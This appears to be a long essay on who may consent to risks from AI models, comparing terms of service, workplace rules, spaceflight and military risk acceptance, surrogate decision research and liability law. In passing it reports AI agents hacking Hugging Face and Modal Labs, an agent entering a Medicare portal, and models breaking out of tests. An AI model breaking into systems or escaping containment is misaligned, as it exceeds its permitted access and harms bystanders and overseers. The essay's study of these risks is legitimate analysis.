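Someone who opens a ChatGPT account in most countries outside Europe agrees to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). She accepts that the output may be wrong, that she must check it, and that she uses it at her "sole risk". OpenAI is liable to her for at most $100 or the fees she paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. She also gives up jury trials and class actions and agrees to take most disputes to an arbitrator, although she can opt out of arbitration within 30 days.

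Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also cover what Claude does on a user's behalf, such as operating software. The user accepts responsibility for all these actions and acknowledges that they may not work as she intended. Anthropic limits its liability to $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater. Where the law allows such limits, someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic.

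These warnings do some good, because a user who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes and still asks it about a medicine has knowingly accepted some of the danger. But neither company's warnings to users cover model-level risk, such as the chance that a model helps a stranger attack a hospital or breaks out of a test. A determined user could learn more from the safety reports that both companies publish elsewhere, but few people read even the terms. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network whose terms required them to give up their first-born child as payment. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, they report that 98 per cent missed this clause and another about sharing data with the National Security Agency.

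Refusing the terms does not remove the risk a person bears without using the product, so better warnings would not fix the problem. Suppose using a product adds a yearly risk *u* to a person's life, and the model exposes her to a yearly risk *s* whether she uses it or not. Closing her account removes *u*/(*u* + *s*) of the total. If *u* is one in 100,000 and *s* is one in a million, leaving removes 91 per cent of the risk. If *s* is instead one in 1,000, leaving removes only 1 per cent. Her agreement can therefore amount to consent to the risk that comes from using the product, but not to the risk she bears either way.

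The terms can also leave a user with fewer legal rights than a bystander. A bystander has not agreed to them, so if she could trace an injury to a model and prove fault, the limit on liability would not bind her. Anthropic also requires users to cover its losses from claims that arise from their use of the service. If Claude harmed a stranger while carrying out a user's task and the stranger sued Anthropic, the company could in principle ask the user to pay.

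### When an employer or school accepts the terms

Many people use AI under terms that somebody else accepted. OpenAI requires anyone who opens an account for another person or an organisation to have the authority to accept the terms on their behalf. If an employee signs up with a work email address, her account may later be transferred to her employer, whose administrator can then read her conversations and cut off her access. OpenAI promises to notify her of the transfer unless her employer has already told her that it may control the account.

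A manager who can sign contracts for a hospital can commit its money and set its rules. The nurses and patients did not give him that authority, so his signature cannot count as their consent to personal danger. The hospital has accepted the risk in the risk manager's sense, but it still owes the nurses a separate explanation and a way to object.

Schools have a better claim to decide for others, because children need someone to decide for them and the law already gives schools some of a parent's role. That role is limited. American regulators, for example, have let schools consent in place of parents when a company collects young children's data, but only for educational purposes. OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026) are an agreement between the company and the teacher about how she may use the product. Pupils who have to attend her class cannot easily refuse what she does with it. Neither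 she nor the school has authority to accept model-level risk for the pupils, who would face it even if the school banned computers.

### Pay and the right to refuse

Economists compare wages to estimate how much extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. If workers accept $1,000 a year more for a job that adds a one in 10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 workers together receive $10 million for one expected death. US federal agencies can add up to 25 per cent to the basic pay of many employees for hazardous duty. Extra pay is evidence of acceptance only if workers knew about the danger and could reasonably have taken a safer job.

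AI companies pay their technical staff very well, and one could see part of that pay as compensation for danger. But most of the people exposed to that danger receive nothing. At the rate above, a developer that exposed eight billion people to a one in a million chance of death would owe each of them $10, or $80 billion in total. Anyone who turned down the $10 would still be exposed, unlike a worker who turns down a dangerous job.

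Employees can sometimes refuse a dangerous task without resigning. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire-mesh screen from which a colleague had fallen to his death less than two weeks earlier. The US Supreme Court upheld a rule that protects employees who refuse in good faith because they reasonably fear death or serious injury, have no reasonable alternative and have no time to get the authorities to act. The rule concerns danger to the workers themselves, so it would probably not help an engineer who refused to start a training run because it might harm people outside the company.

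British law goes further and also protects workers who take appropriate steps to shield "other persons" from serious and imminent danger. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef had refused to cook chicken he considered unfit to eat, and an appeal tribunal held that "other persons" includes the public. An AI engineer could rely on that case, but would still have to show a reasonable belief that the danger was serious and imminent, which is harder for a model that has not yet been trained than for food that seems unfit to eat.

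An employee who refuses a task also withdraws only his own labour. The company can give the task to somebody else, and he is still exposed to the result.

### How developers' staff can warn others

Unlike users and bystanders, some of a developer's employees can see the evidence of risk, and whistleblower laws let them report it. Under California's SB 53, a large developer may not punish an employee who works on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The developer must also run an anonymous channel for such reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates on its response.

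The protection against retaliation leaves out many engineers who do not work on safety incidents but may still notice something alarming. The law is still useful because many other whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, and much of what could go wrong with a frontier model is legal. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. None of these laws lets an employee stop a release.

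On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and by early August it had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026). The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

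Mowshowitz reproduces the full text of an open letter from frontier lab employees in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories warn of "a real risk" that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it, and say that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

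Some signatories wrote as people who are themselves exposed to the risks. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), an early copy of the signatures and comments, includes a Google engineer's remark that AI could harm its creators as much as anyone else. An Anthropic employee wrote that developing technology "shouldn't require a leap of faith for our continued survival." These employees earn their living from AI and know more about it than almost anyone, but they do not regard their employment as consent to the danger.

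They also spoke for others, since they argued in the letter that "society at large" may need to buy time. Nobody appointed them, so they are informal representatives in Salkin's sense. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, a signatory, wrote that democratic processes, not individual companies, should determine the pace of progress. Asking for the option to slow down is also easier to justify on behalf of strangers than accepting a risk for them, because it leaves open whether to slow down.

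It is hard to tell how many of their colleagues agree. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that puts signatories at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. People who did not sign may have disagreed, been busy or never seen the letter. In the early copy, 267 of 1,134 signatories were anonymous, which suggests that some were wary of being identified even though Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Those endorsements, and the signature of Anthropic's chief executive, also make the letter less of an independent check on management.

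Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter understated the danger. The signatories begin by saying that AI could bring a dramatically better future, but that this is not guaranteed. Soares replied that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge was likely to collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Milder wording probably attracted more signatures, as Mowshowitz argues. But when an informal representative softens a warning to win support, the people he speaks for get a less accurate picture of their risk.

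### Workers whose employer deploys AI

A nurse whose hospital installs an AI agent knows less about it than an engineer at the developer and has less choice about using it than a private user. Her best protection is often collective. In German companies with at least five permanent employees, for example, the staff can elect a works council. The employer must tell the council in good time about plans to use AI, and the council can bring in an expert at the employer's expense to assess it. If the system can monitor the staff's behaviour or performance, the employer needs the council's agreement. If the employer and the council cannot agree, a conciliation board settles the matter.

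A German works council can bargain over how a workplace uses AI, but this power is limited. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg ruled against a council that wanted to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The employer could not see what staff typed, so the court found that the council's right to a say over monitoring technology did not apply. Works councils also have no say in how a developer trains a model.

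The EU AI Act adds a weaker right. Before an employer uses a high-risk AI system at work, such as one that ranks job applicants or evaluates staff, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives. The duty does not require anyone's agreement, and it has been postponed to December 2027 for such systems. It is unlikely to cover much of the nurse's exposure to model-level risk, because the Act classes these systems as high-risk mainly by what employers use them for.

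Workers may also take the blame when a system fails. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, partly because it did not allow for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been watching a television programme on her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver behaved badly, but she had no part in designing software that relied so heavily on her attention.

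### What is owed to bystanders

Herzberg was a bystander, so no form signed by a passenger or a driver could have covered her. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply the roles of beneficiary, decision-maker and exposed person to self-driving taxis. They class passengers as end-users, and pedestrians and other road users as non-users directly affected by the system's decisions. On their account, the developer must answer to both groups for how the car behaves. A passenger can at least decline the ride, but a pedestrian depends on the developer's decisions whenever she crosses a street where the cars operate.

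Pedestrians also cannot rely on passengers to protect them. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found that 76 per cent of participants thought a self-driving car should sacrifice its one passenger to save ten pedestrians, but participants preferred to buy a car that would protect its passengers. In 2017, a German government ethics commission concluded that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

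A defender of self-driving cars can reply that bystanders may gain the most. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reported in 2025 that its cars had about 90 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If the company's own figure is right, replacing human drivers makes pedestrians safer and gives them much less reason to object. A frontier developer could make the same argument only if its model replaced something more dangerous, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal did not replace any existing threat to Services Australia.

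American rules for medical research require ethics committees to weigh the risks to a study's participants, but do not expressly require the same for people outside it. Some researchers protect outsiders anyway. In 2017 a team at the University of Antwerp tested new live polio vaccines on 30 volunteers, who consented to the risk to themselves but could have passed the weakened virus to other people. To protect those people, the team housed the volunteers for 28 days in a purpose-built village of shipping containers.

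Sometimes the right response is to wait. In February 2017, an ethics panel advised American health agencies not to deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus yet, partly because the volunteers might infect sexual partners or harm unborn children. Researchers ran such a study once more was known about the virus. They excluded pregnant women and kept participants in a closed unit after infecting them.

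In both cases the researchers treated outsiders' lack of consent as a reason to contain the experiment. OpenAI gave its experimental model access to the live internet, so bystanders had less protection from it than the people of Antwerp had from 30 vaccinated volunteers.

### How spaceflight, the military and NASA separate the groups

American commercial spaceflight has separate rules for people who agree to a risk and people who do not. FAA's *Informed Consent Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*, a draft guide to existing regulations, says a company must tell each passenger in writing about the hazards and the vehicle's safety record. The company must also say that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and must let the passenger ask questions in person. The passenger, who must be at least 18, then signs a form that, according to the Code of Federal Regulations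 (2016), names the vehicle and states that she understands the risk and is on board voluntarily.

eCFR's *Safety criteria* sets numerical limits for each launch to protect people on the ground. "Casualties" here means deaths and serious injuries.

| Person | Main protection | Limit on individual risk | Limit on total expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Full written disclosure and signed consent | None | None |
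| Crew | Written notice that the government has not certified the vehicle | None | None |
| Neighbouring operations personnel, who do essential work at or near the site | Numerical limits | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Other members of the public, except people in aircraft | Numerical limits | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |

A passenger's signature does not relax the limits on risk to the public. The operator must also guard against unlikely but very harmful failures, for example by being able to end the flight of an off-course rocket before it reaches a populated area. Passengers have weaker protection. In *FAA's informed consent rules leave space tourists flying blind*, the law firm Procido LLP criticizes the rules for requiring companies to describe risks only at a "general system level" and for neglecting harm to health that appears later. Even so, a space tourist gets a much fuller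 explanation of the risks than someone who accepts a chatbot's terms.

Soldiers and astronauts cannot always choose their risks one by one, so the military and NASA have representatives speak for them. Under the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, staff rate each hazard by its severity and probability. Before the responsible official accepts a risk rated "serious" or "high", a user representative must formally agree. This representative is usually a command or agency that speaks for the people who will use the equipment, and must rank as high as the official who accepts the risk. In a test, the command responsible for the people exposed takes this role. The standard does not require the representative's agreement for a risk rated "medium", and a hazard that could kill people may get that rating if it is improbable enough, which the standard's example puts at below one in a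 million over a system's life.

NASA requires two separate decisions when a programme puts people's safety at risk. The people taking the risk, or their official spokesperson and supervisors, must formally consent to it, and the responsible manager must formally accept it. AI companies generally do not separate these decisions. An astronaut can be represented by a colleague or superior who knows the work. The spokesperson for the general public, including people living under the flight path, is NASA's own Administrator, who heads the agency proposing the flight.

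A developer could copy the better part of this arrangement by requiring a representative of the people exposed to agree before any experiment with weakened safeguards. The representative would need the same level of authority as the executive who approves the experiment. This would be useful for staff and corporate customers, who can choose a representative. For bystanders, the representative would have to come from outside the company, or the developer would repeat NASA's weakness.

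### When one failure could harm everyone

All these rules depend on being able to expose one group to a risk more than the others. A nuclear plant can shield its neighbours, and a space company can launch over the ocean. Some harms from AI also fall mainly on one group. A user can accept the chance of bad advice, a works council can negotiate over errors that mainly affect staff, and a developer's employee can agree to work with a model inside a sealed laboratory. It is reasonable to let users and employees accept more of these risks than anyone may impose on a bystander.

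A catastrophe caused by an AI system could harm all three groups at once, and neither being able to leave nor being paid would then protect anyone. The consent of users and employees also could not justify a higher level of this risk, because a developer could not increase the risk to them without increasing it for bystanders too. The limit for bystanders therefore has to apply to everyone, just as the public limit of 1 millisievert would have to apply to a nuclear plant's workers if they and the whole town received the same dose.

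Users and developers' staff would still have benefited more before a catastrophe, and it might hit people in poor countries or on hospital wards harder. Staff would also still know more than anyone else, which gives them a stronger duty to warn others but no greater right to accept the risk for them. Users' subscriptions help to pay for the danger, which could be a reason to make them contribute more to compensation, but a user cannot take on a bystander's share of a risk that reaches both of them.

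A limit on each person's risk is also not enough for such a failure. Suppose a model had a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people. That would barely meet the American launch rule's limit for an individual member of the public, but the expected number of deaths would be 8,000, or 80 million times the rule's limit on total casualties. To meet both limits, a developer would have to show that the chance was below about one in 80 trillion, and no developer has a way to do that.

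## Whether representatives choose as the people exposed would

Somebody must set any limit that protects users, employees and bystanders alike. On every view except the strictest, that person need not be one of those exposed. How much this matters depends partly on whether people who decide for others choose as those others would. Medicine has the most evidence on this, because relatives often have to decide for patients who cannot speak.

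### How well relatives predict patients' choices

An unconscious patient cannot say whether her husband chose correctly, so researchers use imaginary cases. They might ask a woman, while she is well, to imagine that a stroke has left her in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and to say whether doctors should restart her heart if it stopped. They separately ask her husband to predict her answer. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly about 68 per cent of the time (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*).

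A surrogate who guessed at random would be right about half the time on a yes-or-no question, and even a high score can mean little if most patients give the same answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a test with 200 patient-surrogate pairs and four hypothetical stroke scenarios. In one scenario, the patient could have a standard clot-dissolving drug or enter a randomised trial, so the surrogate had to predict whether the patient would agree to take part in an experiment.

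| | Patient would enter the trial | Patient would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicted yes | 9 | 18 |
| Surrogate predicted no | 34 | 139 |

The surrogates were right in 148 cases, or 74 per cent. Guessing "no" for every patient would have been right in 157. If doctors had followed the surrogates, 27 patients would have entered the trial, two-thirds of whom wanted to refuse.

In the 2006 review, surrogates picked by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand were no more accurate than those who had not. Later evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies on dementia, reports a median accuracy of 71 per cent, and two of the older studies it covers found that surrogates did better after discussing the patient's wishes or values. But *I Wish I Knew* concludes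 from other research that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say that they do not know. If so, the discussions may make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate.

Telling surrogates to choose as the patient would is a simpler remedy and looks more promising. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a second review, in which relatives predicted better when researchers specifically told them to use this standard, known as substituted judgement. Some errors may therefore occur because relatives answer a different question, such as what would be best for the patient or what they would want for themselves. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates could not entirely put their own wishes aside, and suggests that some mistakes reflect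 a different attitude to risk. For example, a cautious husband may know what his wife values but still misjudge which risks she would accept.

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a method that needs no relative. From surveys of Americans in general, they derived a rule that predicts a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that she will again be able to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent. Both figures are higher than 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of such predictions, but surrogates wanted to keep control of their use.

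These results cast doubt on any claim to know what the public would accept. Husbands and wives have usually had decades to learn each other's wishes, whereas a developer or regulator decides for strangers. Several of the studies also found that doctors predicted patients' choices less accurately than relatives did, although doctors know far more about the treatments. Similarly, expertise about a model doesn't show that someone knows how much danger other people would tolerate. A good survey might predict people's choices as well as any representative could, which weakens the claim of proxies who rely on their insight into what people want.

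Families decide for one patient at a time, so a perfect surrogate could make the choice each patient would have made. But a developer that exposes everyone to the same risk makes one decision for all of them. If 60 per cent would accept the risk and 40 per cent would refuse it, even a representative who knew everyone's wishes could match those of at most 60 per cent.

### Taking risks for other people

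Psychologists have also compared the risks people take for themselves with those they take for others. In a typical experiment, some participants choose between a safe option and a gamble for themselves, and others make the same choice for someone else. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu found that, on average, people took slightly more risk for others than for themselves, though the difference depended on the kind of decision.

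That finding gives little support to the hope that people are naturally more careful with other people's safety. It is also weak evidence that developers are reckless, because the average difference is small and an experiment with modest stakes is a poor guide to a decision that could kill millions. An AI executive also differs from most participants because he shares the danger and stands to make a fortune if things go well.

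### One gamble and a million gambles

A representative can know exactly how someone feels about risk and still have a reason to choose differently. Suppose a woman can take a gamble with a 95 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000. Its average payoff is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, but she may reasonably refuse because she will play only once and cannot afford to lose 1,000.

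Now suppose a developer decides whether a million people take the same gamble, and each person's result is independent. About 950,000 will gain and 50,000 will lose, and the average gain will almost certainly be between 44 and 46. To the developer, the gamble looks like a nearly certain profit of about 45 million, even though it looked dangerous to one person.

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the difficulty behind such cases the moral proxy problem. She asks whether a machine that makes decisions for people acts for the individual who uses it or for designers and regulators, who control many machines at once. In one of her examples, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a crash that kills two people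 in another car.

Thoma thinks many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer who decides 100,000 independent cases of this kind can expect 300 deaths if the cars stay in their lanes and 200 if they change. Changing lanes has only about a 0.7 per cent chance of killing more than 250, so at that scale the driver's caution seems unreasonable.

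Thoma does not say that machines should always follow the designer's perspective. If they do, they will make choices that their users would reject even after careful thought, and companies or governments will control decisions that individuals used to make. If machines follow the user's perspective instead, more people will almost certainly die. One response is to let each owner choose how cautious her car should be. Nobody can offer that choice for model-level risk, because cautious and bold people are exposed to the same model.

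The developer's reasoning about a million gambles considers only the average, and 50,000 people still lose 1,000 each. Contractualists who judge by outcomes would want a justification that the developer could give to those people. The reasoning also assumes that the gambles are independent. If they all turn on the same event, there is a 95 per cent chance that everyone gains 100 and a 5 per cent chance that everyone loses 1,000. The expected average is still 45, but the actual average can never be close to 45. The developer is then in the same position as the woman who plays once, except that it could lose a billion of other people's money.

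Even a weak link between the gambles does a lot of damage. Let ρ be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always turn out alike. One gamble has a standard deviation of about 240, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average. For *n* gambles, the standard deviation of the average gain is

240 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

The table applies this to a million gambles.

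| Correlation | Standard deviation of the average gain | Number of independent gambles with the same spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 24 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 76 | 10 |
| 1 | 240 | 1 |

With a correlation of only 0.01, a million gambles give the developer no more safety in numbers than a hundred independent ones would.

Some harms from AI are fairly independent of each other. One user may get bad advice about a medicine while another gets good advice, and a company can reasonably look at the overall rate of such errors, provided that it also answers to the people they hurt. But copies of a model share its flaws, and a catastrophe that reaches everyone is a single gamble, so the developer cannot dismiss an individual's caution about it as a failure to consider the overall rate of harm.

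Thoma mentions an attractive rule for choosing on behalf of people whose attitude to risk is unknown, which is to adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. The rule would favour holding back a dangerous model, but what it favours is less clear when waiting is also dangerous. For a dying man who might be saved by a new treatment, waiting may be the greater risk.

### How experts and the public differ

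Representatives usually rely on expert advice, so it matters whether experts see AI as the public does. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares the views of 4,260 researchers around the world with those of members of the British public. The researchers answered in June and July 2024, and the figures below for the public come from a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics.

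| View | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| The risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Less than 1% | 36% |

The two groups agreed much more about harms. Both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top. Only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk, such as human extinction, when asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

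If these figures are right, a researcher who decided for the public would probably agree with it about what could go wrong but overestimate how much the public expects to gain. The comparison is rough because only about 5 per cent of the researchers invited completed the survey, more than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or other research organisations, and everyone answered before the break-ins of 2026. Someone who ranks another worry first could also still think that even a small chance of extinction is unacceptable.

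A different group of experts sounds much more alarmed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025, in which they answered anonymously over several rounds and saw one another's reasons before revising their answers. They rated 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. They estimated that 18 of these each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments took no further precautions. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5 per cent, which fell to 12 per cent if cost-effective precautions were taken.

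"Catastrophic" here covered more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause, and harms such as the collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not measured frequencies.

The experts also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it, on scales from 1 to 5. The table gives the range of median ratings for most of the 24 risks.

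| Group | Vulnerability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| AI users | 4 to 5 | At most 3 |
| Other people affected, such as consumers and employees | 4 to 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |

Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 to 5 for responsibility. One expert objected to giving much of it to the people affected because they "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

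The study defined responsibility as an obligation to address a risk, together with the ability to do so and a part in causing it, so these ratings don't show that experts want developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. An airline is responsible for maintaining its aircraft, but that doesn't entitle it to decide how many crashes are acceptable. The study also measured what experts thought about the public's exposure, without asking a sample of the public what it would accept.

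The public's answers depend heavily on the question. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The headline overstates this result, because a voter may care a great deal about extinction and still put her rent and health insurance first, especially if no candidate offers to do anything about AI.

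*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults. The survey asked how risky and how beneficial AI would be for society and "for you personally". The table shows the share who chose one of the top two of five answers.

| | For society | For you personally |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 48.6% | 24.1% |
| Beneficial | 25.5% | 25.3% |

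These people saw the benefits and risks as roughly balanced for themselves, but saw a much worse balance for society. A representative who followed the argument from expected benefit and considered only their personal prospects would miss their view about society.

Wording matters just as much in questions about extinction. Roy Morgan (2025), an Australian polling firm, asked 1,413 people whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", and 25 per cent said yes. Anyone who takes the question literally should say yes even if they think the chance is only one in a thousand. Yet the share of Americans who said that extinction was likely was only slightly larger than the share of Australians who said that there was any risk. Differences between the countries may explain part of this, but many people probably take such questions to be about whether they are worried.

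### What risk people would accept

Most of these studies measure what people believe about the risk. A representative also needs to know how much risk people would accept and in return for what, but researchers have rarely asked them this.

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians. Noetel, a psychologist who also worked on the Delphi study, reports that half would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, and that 80 per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

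The first result conflicts sharply with the argument from expected benefit. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, a person who could expect another 40 years, and would gain 20 more from AI, should accept up to a 33 per cent chance of being killed. Half of these Australians refused a risk at most one-thirtieth as large, even though the offer also included a solution to climate change. Those who refused may care about their children or the future of humanity as well as their own lifespan, or they may doubt that anyone would deliver the benefits. Häggström guessed that most people would find such bargains absurd, and the survey partly supports him. But if half refused, up to half may have been willing to accept, so no single decision could have satisfied nearly everyone.

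The second result is harder to interpret. As Noetel describes it, the choice about delay does not mention the people who might die while waiting for new treatments, and fewer respondents might have supported a delay if it had. The survey also found that 94 per cent expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. This shows a clear demand for caution but does not set a limit on risk, because a released model may affect people for years, while a flight lasts a few hours.

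Quick answers to a survey also differ from considered ones. Few respondents will have thought about a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe before, and some might change their minds after hearing the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard where the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster, before and after a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares and a discussion of about 35 minutes. This method can show whether one speaker changes an audience's beliefs, but a test of informed opinion would need speakers who disagree, and questions about what the audience would accept.

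A study could settle more of the dispute by surveying random samples of perhaps 2,000 adults in each of several countries, including some with no frontier developer. Half would answer immediately. The other half would first spend several days studying evidence that both developers and their critics had checked, and questioning experts from each side.

Each participant would then choose between pairs of futures. The futures would differ in the probability of catastrophe, from one in a million to one in ten, and in whether it would kill a million people or everyone. They would also differ in their benefits, who would receive them, and how many years a safer version would take. Because people find small probabilities hard to judge, some participants would see a one in a thousand chance that everyone dies described as 8 million expected deaths. Asking again six months later would show whether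 the answers were stable.

AI executives, regulators and members of citizens' assemblies would answer the same questions twice, once for themselves and once as they thought the informed public would. When medical researchers gave relatives a similar test, a simple rule based on earlier polls did as well as the relatives, so the comparison should include such a rule. If executives accepted a 1 per cent risk and most informed people refused anything above 0.1 per cent, developers could no longer say that they decide as the public would. If executives predicted the public's answers well but ignored them when choosing for themselves, better information would not solve the problem, and somebody else would need the power to refuse. If people who had studied the evidence answered much as those who had not, regulators could use ordinary surveys for this purpose and would have less need to convene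 an assembly each time.

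## Risks that no one may accept for others

Some philosophers would deny that anybody may accept a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe for everyone else, even if such a study found that most informed people would accept it in return for better medicine. If they are right, there are some risks that no proxy may accept for others, whether the proxy is a company, a regulator or a global assembly.

In a 1972 article, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished three ways the law can protect what belongs to a person. It can require others to get her permission, as they must before they buy her house. People who demand everyone's consent to a risk want safety protected this way. The law can also let others take the thing and pay for it, as a government may take land for a road. Those who would let a company impose a risk and pay for any damage favor this rule. Finally,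 the law can forbid the transfer even if she agrees, as it forbids people to sell themselves into slavery. Those who believe in absolute limits would protect humanity's survival this way.

### Paying for harm instead of asking first

Nozick recognised that a ban on imposing risk without consent would forbid a great deal, so in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he also considers letting people cross others' boundaries if they pay full compensation. Compensation is full if the victim ends up, by her own judgement, no worse off than if nothing had happened. A factory could then pollute a river without first getting consent from everyone downstream, if it fully compensated those who fell ill.

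Nozick does not accept a general rule that people may infringe someone's rights as long as they pay compensation, partly because whoever does so would keep all the gain. Suppose a woman would sell her land for $100,000 and a developer would pay up to $500,000. If they bargained, they would share the $400,000 difference. If the developer may take the land and compensate her, he owes her only $100,000 and keeps the whole difference. An AI company that pays only for damage gets the same advantage over the people it endangers.

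Nozick also objects that if anyone could break a stranger's arm and pay for it afterwards, everyone would live in fear, and nobody would compensate those who were frightened but never attacked. He therefore asks whether people would still dread a harm if they knew they would receive full compensation. Few people dread a dented car that somebody else will pay to repair, but a promise of payment would do much less to reassure a father who fears that a virus designed with AI will kill his children.

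A company could instead pay everyone it endangers, whether or not they come to harm. This fits better with the view that exposing people to risk wrongs them, and it pays people who would be killed and so could not claim compensation afterwards. But if the payments matched the extra wages people accept for dangerous work, the total would be enormous, and people who refused the money would still be in danger.

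### Strict liability and insurance

Strict liability is the part of existing law closest to Nozick's proposal. It makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, whereas under the ordinary rule of negligence a victim has to show that the company knew or should have known about the danger and failed to take reasonable care. A New York Times editorial, reprinted by DT Next, gives the example of a tiger that bites a neighbour. The owner is liable no matter how well they trained or guarded the animal. American law applies strict liability to some especially dangerous activities, such as storing toxic chemicals, and the law professor Bryan Choi notes that lawmakers also applied it to early aviation.

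The choice of rule matters for AI because models do unexpected things. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, points out that negligence is hard to prove when a model misbehaves in a new way. He says the result could be "victims without perpetrators". In California, a developer cannot defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Athrappully (2026), but the victim must still prove the rest of her case.

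Strict liability also gives the company a reason to act on what it knows. Suppose a training run has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 million of damage. A company that would always have to pay for the damage should be willing to spend up to $5 million to remove the danger, and no regulator needs to calculate this figure. If the company buys insurance, the public also benefits from the insurer's judgment of the risk. The insurer has its own money at stake, so the developer cannot easily persuade it with a safety report, and it can charge more for weak safeguards or refuse cover.

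### Where compensation fails

Nozick's standard of full compensation cannot be met for someone who has died. Courts let relatives sue over a death, which compensates them for their own loss and may make companies more careful. These lawsuits give nothing to the person who bore the risk, and no relatives would be left to bring them if everyone died.

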